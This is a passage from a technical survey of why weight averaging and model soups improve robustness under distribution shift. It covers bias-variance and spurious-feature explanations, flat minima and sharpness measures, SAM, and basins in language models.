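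At α = 0.5 the factor in front is 1/8. With a second derivative of 0.8 and a variance term of 0.3, the soup's loss is about 0.06 lower than the ensemble's. If the variance term were 1.2 instead, the soup's loss would be 0.05 higher. The variance term is the second derivative that the loss would have if the class scores changed linearly between the models, so a soup has a lower loss than the ensemble only where the actual second derivative is larger than that.

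Wortsman and colleagues checked the formula on models trained with different learning rates, augmentation and seeds. Its predictions correlated strongly with the true differences in loss and error, and usually had the right sign. It fitted poorly for models trained with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. These models lie far from θ0, and the greedy soup often excludes them.

The main objection to the ensemble explanation is that soups often beat ensembles under distribution shift. When Wortsman and colleagues compared soups and ensembles of two CLIP models, the ensembles were usually slightly more accurate on ImageNet and the soups more accurate on the shifted sets. For the much larger ViT-G/14, a greedy output ensemble matched the greedy soup on ImageNet, at 90.9%. Under shift, the ensemble scored 84.3%, no better than the best single model and 0.7 points below the soup. If soups worked only by approximating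 ensembles, they should do about as well as ensembles but not consistently better.

The formula allows for such a result but doesn't explain it. Models tend to disagree more on unfamiliar images, and their average tends to be less confident, so the term that favours the ensemble should grow. For soups to do better anyway, the loss on shifted data has to curve upwards even more strongly, and this curvature is an input to the formula.

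### How averaging reduces variance

Ramé and colleagues ask how large the error of averaged weights is on average over many possible training runs. The runs can differ in random seed, settings and training data. For squared error, they obtain

expected error = E[ bias² + (1/M) var + ((M − 1)/M) cov ] + O(Δ̄²),

where the average E is over OOD examples. The formula has four terms.

- The bias is the difference between the correct output and the mean prediction over all possible runs.
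- The variance measures how far a single run's prediction typically lies from that mean.
- The covariance measures how far two runs deviate from the mean in the same direction.
- The locality term, O(Δ̄²), is the error of the ensemble approximation, and it grows with the squared distance between the models and their average.

Averaging M similar runs leaves the bias unchanged, because their mean has the same expected prediction as one run. It divides the variance by M but adds a covariance term. If all runs made identical predictions, the covariance would equal the variance and averaging would have no effect. The covariance can't exceed the variance, so averaged weights are at least as good as a single run in expectation, apart from the locality term.

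The table gives the expected error for two invented cases where a single model has the same error, leaving out the locality term.

| Models averaged | Mostly variance (bias² 0.10, var 0.40, cov 0.10) | Mostly bias (bias² 0.40, var 0.10, cov 0.025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.43 |

Averaging 20 models removes more than half of the error in the first case and about a seventh in the second.

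### Shifts in the images and shifts in the labels

The kind of shift determines which case applies. In a diversity shift, the inputs change but the correct label for a given input stays the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs must recognize drawings. In a correlation shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes. The standard example is ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label during training but points to the wrong label at test time.

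Ramé and colleagues argue that a diversity shift mainly raises the variance. Their proof assumes a very wide network, which behaves like a standard statistical model called a Gaussian process, and training examples that barely resemble each other. In the simplest case the variance of the prediction for an input x is

var(x) = K(x, x) − (1/λ) Σ K(x, x_s)²,

where the sum is over the training examples x_s, K measures how similar two inputs are to the network, and λ is the similarity of a training example to itself. Suppose K(x, x) and λ are both 1. A test image with similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two training images, and zero to the rest, has a variance of 1 − 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.39. If the similarities are 0.2 and 0.1, the variance is 0.95. The less a test image resembles the training data, the less the training data determine the prediction, so different runs disagree more.

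A correlation shift raises the bias instead. If colour predicts the label in training, every model learns to use colour and makes the same mistake when the relation reverses. Averaging can't correct a shared mistake, and Ramé and colleagues report that weight averaging fails on ColoredMNIST.

This division is only approximate, because their expression for the bias includes a second part, which comes from test inputs unlike anything in the training distribution. A diversity shift can also increase this part, and averaging doesn't reduce it. They suggest that good pretraining can reduce it by giving these inputs features similar to those of the training inputs.

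### Tests on DomainBed

According to earlier work that Ramé and colleagues cite, diversity shift dominates in all five DomainBed datasets, so weight averaging should help there. Their method, DiWA (diverse weight averaging), is a model soup for this benchmark. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 20 times on each of three random splits of the training data, with learning rates between 10⁻⁵ and 5·10⁻⁵. All runs start with the same output layer, either random or trained beforehand on frozen features. The table gives mean OOD accuracy (%) over the five datasets.

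| Method | Random output layer | Output layer trained first |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 runs by ID accuracy | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| Weight average along one run | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| Output ensemble of 20 runs | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| Weight average of 20 runs | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Weight average of 60 runs, from all three splits | 67.1 | 68.0 |

Averaging weights along one run gives most of the gain. Averaging across separate runs adds 0.2 points when the output layer starts out random and 0.5 points when it is trained first. With the trained output layer, five runs were enough to reach 67.1%.

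Comparing the models' mistakes gives more direct evidence for the variance explanation. For pairs of OfficeHome models, Ramé and colleagues divided the number of different errors by the number of shared errors. Groups with a higher ratio gained more from averaging, and this effect grew with the number of models. The formula predicts both results, since the factor multiplying the covariance rises from 0.5 for two models to 0.89 for nine. Models from separate runs also made more varied mistakes than checkpoints from one run, and the accuracy of their average rose further as more models were added.

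Training with different objectives increased diversity again. On the artworks in OfficeHome, the averaged weights of 20 ordinary runs scored 67.3%. Averaged weights from runs trained with two other methods, Mixup and Coral, scored 67.8% and 67.7%, and averaging a mixture of all three kinds of run gave 68.4%. The mixture beat each method on its own, so diversity probably explains part of its advantage, although the differences are close to the variation between data splits.

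The theory fits soups better than it fits WiSE-FT. It assumes all the models come from the same distribution of training runs, which is reasonable for 20 fine-tuning runs with randomly drawn settings. The pretrained weights θ0 do not come from that distribution, and zero-shot CLIP makes systematically different predictions from a fine-tuned model. Interpolating between them can therefore change the bias as well as the variance.

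### Models that rely on different misleading features

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, sorted the images in ImageNet and its five shifted test sets by whether the pretrained, fine-tuned and interpolated (WiSE-FT) CLIP models classified them correctly. The interpolated model was right on many images that both original models got wrong. Images that both original models got right and the interpolated model got wrong made up only about 0.5% of each test set.

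Some of these corrections could be accidents of averaging a non-linear network, so Lin and colleagues subtracted the share of opposite cases, in which both original models were right and the interpolated model was wrong. A substantial gain remained, especially on the shifted sets. On ImageNet-R, this remaining gain was larger than the interpolated model's total improvement over the better original model, so the interpolated model must have lost accuracy on images that exactly one of the original models classified correctly.

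They explain the corrections with two kinds of feature. An invariant feature, such as an object's shape, indicates the right class in every dataset. A spurious feature, such as the background, indicates the right class in the training data but may not elsewhere. Two models that rely on different spurious features tend to make different mistakes, which can cancel out.

Suppose two models are trained to distinguish mugs, hammers and shoes. In the training photographs, mugs are white and stand in kitchens, hammers are grey and lie on workbenches, and shoes are brown and lie on carpets. Model A has learned to use shape and background, while model B has learned to use shape and colour. The test image shows a brown mug on a workbench.

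| Model | Mug | Hammer | Shoe | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (shape and background) | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.1 | hammer |
| B (shape and colour) | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.5 | shoe |
| Average of the scores | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | mug |

The workbench misleads A, and the colour misleads B. Averaging nearly halves the score of each wrong class, because only one model scores it highly, but hardly changes the score for "mug", which both models score highly. If B also relied on the background and scored the image 1.8, 2.5 and 0.2, the averages would be 1.9, 2.55 and 0.15, and the answer would still be "hammer".

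Lin and colleagues turn this idea into a probability model. In one example with three classes, each model uses two invariant and three spurious features, and each feature adds one point to the class it indicates. On shifted data, each spurious feature breaks with probability p and then indicates one of the three classes at random. A single model is certain to be wrong only if all three spurious features indicate the same wrong class. The correct class ties with a wrong one if two spurious features indicate that wrong class and the third indicates the other wrong class. With p = 0.9, these cases have probabilities of 5.4% and 16.2%, so a model that breaks ties at random is right 86.5% of the time.

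A combination of two such models with no features in common has four invariant features that support the right class, so it can fail only if at least four of its six spurious features indicate the same wrong class. Its accuracy is 97.3%. It uses more spurious features than either model, but each has less influence on the result.

The derivation assumes unlimited training data, features that break independently, and two models of similar quality. If one model uses five invariant features and the other none, combining them can give lower accuracy than the better model alone. The independence assumption is also doubtful for real images, because a change from photographs to sketches removes colour, texture and background at once.

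To test the idea, Lin and colleagues built MultiColorMNIST, in which 32 colour patches surround each handwritten digit. During training, each patch's colour indicates the digit. At test time, each patch takes a random colour with probability p. They compared this dataset with a version where all 32 patches share one colour and so act as a single spurious feature. The table gives accuracy (%) at p = 0.8 for small networks trained from different random weights.

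| Dataset | Two single networks | Output ensemble of 2 | Output ensemble of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 independent colours | 48.6 and 49.3 | 55.3 | 64.9 |
| One colour | 27.9 and 28.1 | 27.9 | 27.8 |

The ensemble helps only when the networks can learn different spurious features. Lin and colleagues blacked out one patch at a time and confirmed that the two networks relied on different patches. They had no suitable pretrained model for this dataset, so they couldn't test weight averages on it.

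### Why shared features count for more in averaged weights

The spurious-feature theory also offers a reason why weight averages can beat output ensembles. In the simplified network of Lin and colleagues, one layer selects features and a second turns them into class scores. Averaging the weights combines the two models' feature selections and scoring layers. A feature that both models use enters twice in each layer, so it counts 2 × 2 = 4 times as much as a feature that only one model uses, compared with twice as much in an output ensemble.

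For the mug, both models use shape. Suppose the test image shows a grey mug on a workbench, where background and colour both indicate "hammer", and each feature is equally strong. The output ensemble gives 2 points to "mug" and 2 to "hammer" (1 each from background and colour), which is a tie. The averaged weights give 4 points to "mug" and 2 to "hammer", which is correct. But the averaged weights give the wrong answer if the shared feature is spurious. If both models use the background, but one uses the mug's handle and the other its rim, the averaged weights give 4 points to "hammer" and 2 to "mug".

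Weight averaging should therefore beat the ensemble when the models share mainly invariant features. The accuracies (in %) from Lin and colleagues' simulations with p = 0.9 are consistent with this prediction.

| Features of each model | Shared features | Single models | Output ensemble | Weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 invariant, 3 spurious | none | 86.6 and 86.6 | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| 2 invariant, 3 spurious | 1 invariant, 1 spurious | 86.6 and 86.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 |
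| 5 invariant, 20 spurious | 4 invariant, 1 spurious | 94.3 and 93.9 | 98.9 | 99.9 |

Lin and colleagues expand a two-layer network around θ0 and find that averaging weights and averaging outputs give the same constant and linear terms, so a first-order approximation cannot explain why the two methods differ. The difference comes from the product of the changes in the two layers, which gives shared features their extra influence.

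This is harder to check in real networks, whose features don't come with labels. Lin and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. The pretrained and fine-tuned CLIP models relied on different parts, and the interpolated model relied on a wider range of them. But Grad-CAM doesn't establish whether a shared feature is invariant or spurious.

### Overconfident fine-tuned models

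Mistakes cancel only if both models' scores have a similar scale. Suppose model B in the mug example gave scores three times as large: 5.4, 0.6 and 7.5. The average with A would be 3.7 for "mug", 1.6 for "hammer" and 3.8 for "shoe", so the answer would be "shoe", the same mistake B makes alone.

Fine-tuned CLIP has this problem on shifted data. Lin and colleagues found that it classified only 37% of ImageNet-A images correctly but gave its chosen class an average probability of over 70%. Zero-shot CLIP's confidence matched its accuracy much better. They fine-tuned with label smoothing, which replaces a target probability of 1 with a lower value, and with Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Both make the model less confident. The table gives accuracy (%) for CLIP ViT-B/16.

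| Fine-tuning | ImageNet, before and after interpolation | Mean of five shifts, before and after interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.3, then 81.7 | 53.8, then 63.0 |
| Label smoothing | 82.0, then 82.1 | 54.3, then 63.9 |
| Mixup and label smoothing | 82.9, then 81.6 | 56.6, then 64.9 |

Lin and colleagues call the combined method BANG, and it scores 1.9 points higher under shift than ordinary WiSE-FT. BANG also starts from a better fine-tuned model, which could explain the gain by itself. To check this, they divided the ordinary fine-tuned model's weights by a constant before averaging, and the averaged model did nearly as well as BANG. This supports their explanation, but shrinking the fine-tuned weights also gives θ0 relatively more influence. Lowering α to 0.4 has much the same effect, and it also helps slightly under shift.

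### Where the explanations predict different results

If variance were all that mattered, more varied models would always make a better average. Ramé and colleagues tested this on the artworks in OfficeHome by giving the runs different random output layers, or by drawing their settings from much wider ranges. The table shows the accuracy (in %) of each combination of 20 models.

| Training runs | Weight average | Output ensemble |
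|---|---|---|
| Same initial output layer, similar settings | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| Different initial output layers, similar settings | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Same initial output layer, widely varied settings | 56.6 | 64.3 |

The diversity from different output layers improved the ensemble but harmed the weight average. The locality term explains this, because the first-order approximation fails when the weights are too far apart. Widely varied settings harmed both, partly because some of the individual models were poor. Weight averages therefore beat ensembles only within a limited range of distances between the weights, and a complete explanation has to cover the results both inside and outside that range.

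The theories seem to conflict on spurious correlations. Ramé and colleagues expect averaging to fail when the relation between features and labels changes, while Lin and colleagues expect it to help if there are many spurious features and the models use different ones. Part of the conflict comes from how they define bias and variance. Lin and colleagues describe the errors in their theory as bias, because unlimited training data leave no noise to fit. Ramé and colleagues count any difference between runs as variance, including a difference in which colour patches the networks use, so the gain with 32 independent colours could count as a reduction in variance under their definition. With one colour, all the networks make the same mistake, and both theories correctly predict no gain.

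Averaging 50 CLIP models that differ only in random seed should remove nearly all the variance due to the seed. So lower variance alone can't explain why a Model Stock merge of θ0 with only two such models did better under shift than that average. The spurious-feature theory can explain it, since zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP probably differ more in the features they use than two fine-tuned models do. But θ0 was also more accurate than the fine-tuned models on some of the shifted data, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

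If diversity causes the gains, training models to differ should increase them. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tested this with ensembles rather than weight averages. In the image experiments, which trained linear classifiers on the networks' features, ensembles that used CKA to encourage different features did substantially better than ordinary ensembles, whose members differ only by chance. Projected gradient descent, another way to force networks to learn different features, gave no improvement over ordinary ensembles on OOD data. In language modelling, none of the variants he tried had a lower OOD loss than an ordinary ensemble. Making models differ is evidently not enough by itself, and for weight averages the extra differences could push the models too far apart to combine.

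## Whether flat minima are more robust

Among CLIP models fine-tuned from the same weights, the flatter ones tended to do worse on shifted data, and training methods designed to find flat minima have had mixed results. Some researchers attribute the gains from weight averaging under distribution shift to flatness, because averaging often moves a model from the edge of a low-loss region towards its middle, where the loss surface is flatter.

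The argument for flat minima is that they limit how much the loss rises when a shift in the data moves the loss surface. Suppose the surface keeps its shape but moves slightly to one side. At a distance s from a minimum with curvature h, the loss is ½hs² higher than at the minimum. If the shift moves the minimum by 0.1, the loss at the trained weights rises by 0.005 for a flat minimum with h = 1 and by 0.5 for a sharp one with h = 100.

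A real distribution shift may do more than displace the loss surface. Replacing photographs with sketches, for example, can also change the surface's shape or raise the loss across the whole region around the minimum, and flatness doesn't protect against either.

### SWAD and its bound

Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, made the strongest claim for flatness under distribution shift. They consider a model trained on several domains and tested on an unseen one. Let L_D be the average training loss and L_T the loss on the unseen domain, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They prove that, with high probability,

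L_T(θ) < max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L_D(θ + δ) + ½ Div + C(r).

The first term is the highest training loss within a distance r of θ, so it is low only if the loss is low throughout that neighbourhood. Div measures how much the training domains differ from the test domain, on a scale from 0 to 2. C(r) accounts for the limited number of training images. Only the first term depends on θ, so finding a flat region of low loss lowers the bound.

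The bound is too loose to guarantee anything about a real network. If every test image is a sketch and no training image is, Div is 2, so the second term alone equals the highest possible loss. C(r) is much larger, because part of it grows with the number of weights. For a ResNet-50 with 23 million weights, 10,000 training images and a weight space ten times as wide as r, that part is about 73. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that C(r) goes to infinity as r approaches zero, and attribute this to a loose step in the proof.

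SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely) differs from ordinary SWA by saving weights after every training step and using the validation loss to decide when to start and stop averaging.

1. Fine-tune as usual and track the loss on held-out images from the training domains.
2. Start averaging when this loss stops falling.
3. Stop when the loss has risen 30% above its value at the start and stays there for six iterations (20% for the dataset VLCS).

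If the validation loss is 0.40 when averaging starts, for example, averaging ends once the loss stays above 0.52.

SWAD's mean OOD accuracy on DomainBed is 66.9%, which is 3.6 points above the published figure for ordinary fine-tuning. Cha and colleagues reran that baseline with three times as many training steps on DomainNet, and it scored 64.2%, so the fairer estimate of the gain is 2.7 points.

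They also measured flatness directly on PACS, by moving the trained weights a fixed distance in each of 100 random directions and averaging the rise in loss. SWAD's weights were the flattest in every experiment. On planes through three checkpoints, the checkpoints lay near the edge of a low-loss region and their average lay near the centre.

Better ID accuracy alone doesn't explain the gain. The table gives accuracy (%) on PACS in a separate experiment with held-out ID test images. CutMix trains on images with patches pasted in from other images.

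| Method | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.6 | 85.3 |
| CutMix | 97.6 | 83.8 |
| SWA | 97.1 | 85.9 |
| SWAD | 97.7 | 87.1 |

CutMix and SWAD improve ID accuracy about equally, but only SWAD improves OOD accuracy.

These results don't isolate flatness, because averaging also reduces the variance between training runs. SWAD's advantage over SWA may also have a cause other than flatness, since leaving out overfitted weights seems to matter at least as much as averaging more of them. On PACS and VLCS, SWA with a constant learning rate averaged 81.6% accuracy and SWAD 83.0%. Saving weights at every step over a fixed part of the run gave 81.7%, while choosing when averaging starts and ends, without saving every step, gave 82.2%.

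### Average-case and worst-case sharpness

Testing the flatness claim on individual models requires a number for how sharp each one is. The two usual measures are

S_avg(θ) = E[L_D(θ + δ)] − L_D(θ),

S_max(θ) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L_D(θ + δ) − L_D(θ).

For average-case sharpness S_avg, each entry of δ comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation r. For worst-case sharpness S_max, δ is the most harmful perturbation of length at most r. At a minimum and for small r, S_avg is about ½r² times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and S_max is about ½r² times the largest eigenvalue.

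The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose model A has curvatures of 10, 1 and 1 in three directions, and model B has a curvature of 5 in all three. With r = 0.1, average-case sharpness is 0.06 for A and 0.075 for B, so B is sharper. Worst-case sharpness is 0.05 for A and 0.025 for B, so A is sharper. (The average can exceed the worst case because a random δ with this spread is usually longer than r.)

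Worst-case sharpness at a small perturbation radius r depends mostly on the slope of the loss, rather than its curvature, when the weights are not at a minimum. This matters for large image models, whose training often stops well before the training error reaches zero.

### Rescaling two layers

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that multiplying one ReLU layer's weights by 10 and the next layer's by 1/10 changes sharpness without changing any prediction. The same rescaling also distorts loss plots.

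A two-layer ReLU network with one weight in each layer and no biases outputs w₂ · max(w₁x, 0). If its only training example is x = 1 with correct output 1, its squared-error loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² for positive w₁. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function and zero loss. But if w₂ increases by 0.1, the first network outputs 1.1 and its loss rises to 0.005, while the second outputs 2 and its loss rises to 0.5.

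The Hessians at the two points are

H(1, 1) = [[1, 1], [1, 1]] and H(10, 0.1) = [[0.01, 1], [1, 100]].

Rescaling raises the Hessian's largest eigenvalue from 2 to 100.01, because it divides the first layer's curvature by 100 and multiplies the second layer's by 100. A more extreme factor can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily high without changing how the network generalizes.

Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region also fails. In the example, the loss is zero all along the endless curve w₂ = 1/w₁. Dinh and colleagues prove that in such networks the low-loss region around every minimum has infinite volume, except for minima where a whole layer is zero, so these minima are all equally flat by this measure.

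These results show that a network can generalize well even when its unscaled sharpness is high. Unscaled sharpness could still predict which networks do well in practice, since ordinary training may rarely produce such lopsided weights.

### Adaptive sharpness

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, removed the problem by scaling each weight's perturbation to the size of the weight. Adaptive worst-case sharpness limits the relative changes δ_i/|θ_i| rather than δ itself. This resembles the filter normalization of Li and colleagues, but applies to single weights instead of whole filters.

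In the two-layer example, a relative change of 10% adds 0.1 to each weight at (1, 1). At (10, 0.1), it adds 1 to the first weight and 0.01 to the second. Both networks then output 1.21, and their loss rises to 0.022. More generally, multiplying a weight by any factor multiplies its permitted change by the same factor, so any rescaling that preserves the function also preserves adaptive sharpness.

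Adaptive sharpness still depends on how confident a classifier is. Once a classifier classifies all its training images correctly, scaling up its output layer makes the class scores larger and pushes the cross-entropy loss and the sharpness towards zero without changing its predicted classes. One remedy is to divide each image's class scores by their standard deviation before computing the loss.

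### Sharper CLIP models with lower error under shift

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness on the CLIP ViT-B/32 models from *Model soups*. These were 71 versions fine-tuned on ImageNet with random settings, plus the model they started from. The researchers compared the sharpness of each model's ImageNet training loss with its test error on ImageNet and shifted versions of ImageNet.

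They used Kendall's rank correlation τ, the share of model pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. If flatter models were better, sharpness and test error would rise together and τ would be positive. The table gives four of their twelve sharpness measures. For worst-case sharpness with r = 0.002, each weight can change by up to 0.2% of its own size.

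| Adaptive sharpness | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, r = 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.51 | −0.18 | −0.51 | −0.58 |
| Worst case, r = 0.002, normalized scores | 0.04 | −0.10 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.47 | −0.41 |
| Average case, r = 0.001 | 0.13 | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.26 | −0.60 | −0.67 |
| Average case, r = 0.004, normalized scores | −0.19 | −0.21 | 0.26 | −0.03 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

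Sharpness correlates only weakly with error on ImageNet. On most of the shifted sets, sharper models tend to have lower error. On ImageNet-A, τ is −0.58, which means the sharper model was more accurate in 79% of pairs. Across the twelve measures and the four harder shifts, 44 of the 48 correlations are negative. The four positive ones all use average-case sharpness with the largest radius, so the result depends somewhat on the measure.

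The learning rate probably explains much of this pattern. Fine-tuning at a higher rate tends to end in a flatter region, but it also changes CLIP's pretrained features more, which raises error under shift. A model fine-tuned at a high rate can therefore be both flatter and less robust without its flatness causing the errors. The negative correlations show that choosing the flattest model from such a pool would be a mistake, but they don't show that sharpness is beneficial.

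When networks train from random weights, high learning rates often improve generalization, so the same link between learning rate and sharpness can make flatness look helpful. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error, to ensure they were close to a minimum. Among networks with the same data augmentation, sharper ones clearly had higher test error. Across all the networks, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 with normalized scores and −0.36 without. For vision transformers trained the same way, the correlation reached −0.68.

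Andriushchenko and colleagues' BERT results are harder to attribute to the learning rate, because the 50 models they tested, all fine-tuned on MNLI, differed only in random seed. The models' errors on the lexical-overlap part of HANS ranged from 45% to 95%, which left plenty of variation to predict. The correlation between worst-case sharpness and this error ranged from −0.24 to −0.09. For average-case sharpness it ranged from −0.58 to −0.16, so here too the sharper models tended to do better. In Juneja and colleagues' experiments, a BERT model's position relative to the two clusters predicted this error much better than sharpness did.

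One exception comes from 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet from scratch. Among them, average-case sharpness with normalized scores correlated positively with error on ImageNet and all five shifts, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.46. For similar models pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k, these correlations were all negative.

Andriushchenko and colleagues use a simple model to explain why no single definition of sharpness works everywhere. The model's prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, where each coefficient is the product of two weights. When the perturbations are suitably scaled, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute coefficient. For the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0), both measures equal 1. For (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), average-case sharpness is 1.6 and worst-case sharpness is 0.4. Average-case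 sharpness is therefore lower for the first solution, which suits data where only a few inputs matter, while worst-case sharpness is lower for the second, which suits data where all of them matter. The right measure depends on the data, and nobody knows which one is right for photographs.

### Sharpness and the gains from interpolation

Sharpness might still predict which fine-tuned models benefit from interpolation with θ0. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (Abdollahpoorrostam, 2024) used ImageNet-A to test nine CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet. For some, a point between θ0 and θ1 was considerably more accurate than zero-shot CLIP (θ0). For others, which Abdollahpoorrostam calls failures, no point on the line was more accurate than θ0.

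The study measured adaptive average-case sharpness on ImageNet-A itself, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues had used the training loss. Overall sharpness again did not predict OOD accuracy, and flatter models tended to do worse.

Sharpness gave a clearer signal when measured one layer at a time. Abdollahpoorrostam perturbed a single layer of the fine-tuned model, interpolated the whole network as usual, and measured the change in loss. In each failure, at least one layer had a sharpness of nearly zero. The study links such layers to "stragglers", layers that hurt OOD performance when they alone are moved from their pretrained to their fine-tuned weights. Zeroing a random half of the weights in these layers before interpolating prevented the collapse in accuracy.

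Near-zero sharpness in a layer doesn't cleanly separate failures from successes, because the successful models also had a layer with almost no sharpness at the point on the line from θ0 towards θ1 where their accuracy peaked. Near-zero sharpness may therefore mark the point where moving further towards θ1 stops improving accuracy, which for a failure is θ0 itself.

The evidence is also very limited. The study used one shifted dataset, compared layers in four models (two failures and two successes), and tested the pruning on two. Pruning other layers for comparison would show whether the stragglers are responsible.

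### Training for flatness

Comparing trained models can show whether sharpness predicts robustness, but testing whether aiming for flatness improves robustness requires training the same network with and without a method that seeks flat minima. The two results can differ because a training method that lowers sharpness also changes the weights in other ways.

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found that the link between flatness and generalization in two-layer ReLU networks depends on the setting. In some settings, flatness provably guarantees good generalization. In others, some of the flattest models generalize badly, and training methods that minimize sharpness fail too. In a third group, some of the flattest models also generalize badly, but the same methods still find good ones. When these methods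 succeed, flatness is therefore not necessarily the cause. The theory covers ordinary generalization rather than distribution shift.

The best-known method for finding flat minima is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021. It minimizes the highest loss within a distance r of the weights and computes two gradients per step.

1. Compute the gradient g and move uphill to θ + r g/‖g‖.
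2. Compute the gradient at this new point.
3. Return to θ and take an ordinary step with the second gradient.

Suppose the loss is ½(100a² + b²) and the weights are a = 0.1 and b = 1, so the gradient is (10, 1). With r = 0.05, SAM's uphill step moves the weights to about (0.150, 1.005), where the gradient is (15.0, 1.005). SAM's update is therefore about 50% larger than ordinary training's in the steep direction and almost the same in the flat one.

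SAM improved fine-tuned networks only slightly on the DomainBed datasets. Cha and colleagues found that it raised ID accuracy on PACS by 0.8 points but OOD accuracy by only 0.2, a gain within the noise. Its average OOD accuracy over all five datasets was 64.5%, compared with 64.2% for their rerun of ordinary fine-tuning. Combining SAM with SWAD gave 65.5%, lower than SWAD alone. They suggest that averaging helps less with SAM because SAM makes the weights along a training run more similar.

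Ramé and colleagues count these results against the flatness explanation, because SAM optimizes flatness directly and still does worse than weight averaging. But weights averaged with SWAD were flatter than SAM's on PACS, which weakens the objection.

SAM may also flatten the total loss without flattening the loss in each training domain, as Song, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed in *DGSAM*. For example, if a small step in the weights raises the loss by 0.3 on photographs and lowers it by 0.3 on clip art, the average loss doesn't change. Their method perturbs the weights for one domain after another. They report better OOD accuracy than earlier methods and less computation than SAM.

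Schapiro and Zhao (2024) report a more favourable result for SAM in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They compared the optimizer Adam with SAM and seven SAM variants on four small tasks, training networks from scratch. Mean OOD accuracy rose from 66.6% with Adam to 70.0% with SAM. They describe this as a gain of 4.76%, which is the average relative improvement. About two-thirds of the 3.4-point rise comes from one task, handwritten digits with all pixel values shifted upwards, where accuracy rose from 85.0% to 93.9%.

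SAM also ran with a learning rate of 0.01, while the Adam baseline used 0.001. The learning rate affects both sharpness and generalization, so the gain may not come from SAM alone. Schapiro and Zhao themselves point out a gap between the theory for SAM and its measured performance.

Calatrava, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *SAM-on-the-Curve*, applied the idea to the curved paths between independently trained networks. The usual method bends a curve until the average loss along it is low. Their version lowers the highest loss within 0.05 of each sampled point, so that the area around the path is flat too. They trained both kinds of curve between the same two networks on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-18, their version reduced worst-case sharpness at the midpoint from 0.69 to 0.36 and raised accuracy on clean test images from 92.1% to 92.3%.

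The difference was larger on blurred images. The table gives midpoint accuracy (%) at the highest of five blur levels.

| Blur | ResNet-18, standard curve | ResNet-18, flat curve | VGG-16, standard curve | VGG-16, flat curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 30.3 | 36.0 | 36.1 | 39.9 |
| Defocus | 46.4 | 52.4 | 45.8 | 49.9 |
| Glass | 40.3 | 41.0 | 44.9 | 46.0 |
| Motion | 55.4 | 58.8 | 54.3 | 57.8 |

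At the lowest blur level, the two ResNet-18 curves differed by about 0.1 points for three of the four types. A moderate radius worked best under moderate blur, and accuracy along the path collapsed when the radius was too large.

Because the endpoints were the same, the experiment is good evidence that the flatness objective improved these paths. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuning, because the networks started from separate random weights and the midpoint of a curve isn't an average of its two ends. Blur is also a synthetic shift, and Taori and colleagues found that robustness to such shifts often doesn't carry over to natural ones.

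At high blur levels, the loss at the midpoint of the flat curve was well below the average loss of the two endpoints. But Calatrava and colleagues trained the endpoints without SAM and for only 30 epochs, then trained the curve for another 50. Training single networks with SAM might have given the same robustness without a curve, but they didn't try this. They also used only one pair of endpoints per architecture.

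## Basins and weight averaging in language models

Fine-tuning a generative language model on one kind of prompt can change its answers to other kinds. A model fine-tuned on code may get worse at arithmetic, for example, or stop refusing harmful requests. For these models, robustness means keeping such abilities and behaviour. Most of the evidence concerns forgetting, the loss of something the model could do before fine-tuning. Few studies test whether a newly trained skill carries over to unfamiliar problems, which is closer to what ImageNet-Sketch and the other shifted test sets measure.

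### Benchmark scores under random noise

In the image experiments, a basin contains several trained models with no barriers between them. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) use the word for the region around a single model. They move the model's weights θ along a random direction δ to θ + αδ, with δ scaled so that α is the typical change in each weight. At each α, they record the share of a benchmark's questions that the model answers correctly or safely, rather than the loss.

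A model has a σ-basin on a benchmark if noise with standard deviation σ lowers its average score by no more than a small tolerance.

They tested the chat versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Qwen2.5-7B's scores on general knowledge (76%) and school mathematics (84%) did not change up to α = 0.0015, and the model handled all the harmful test requests safely up to α = 0.001. The coding results were less clear.

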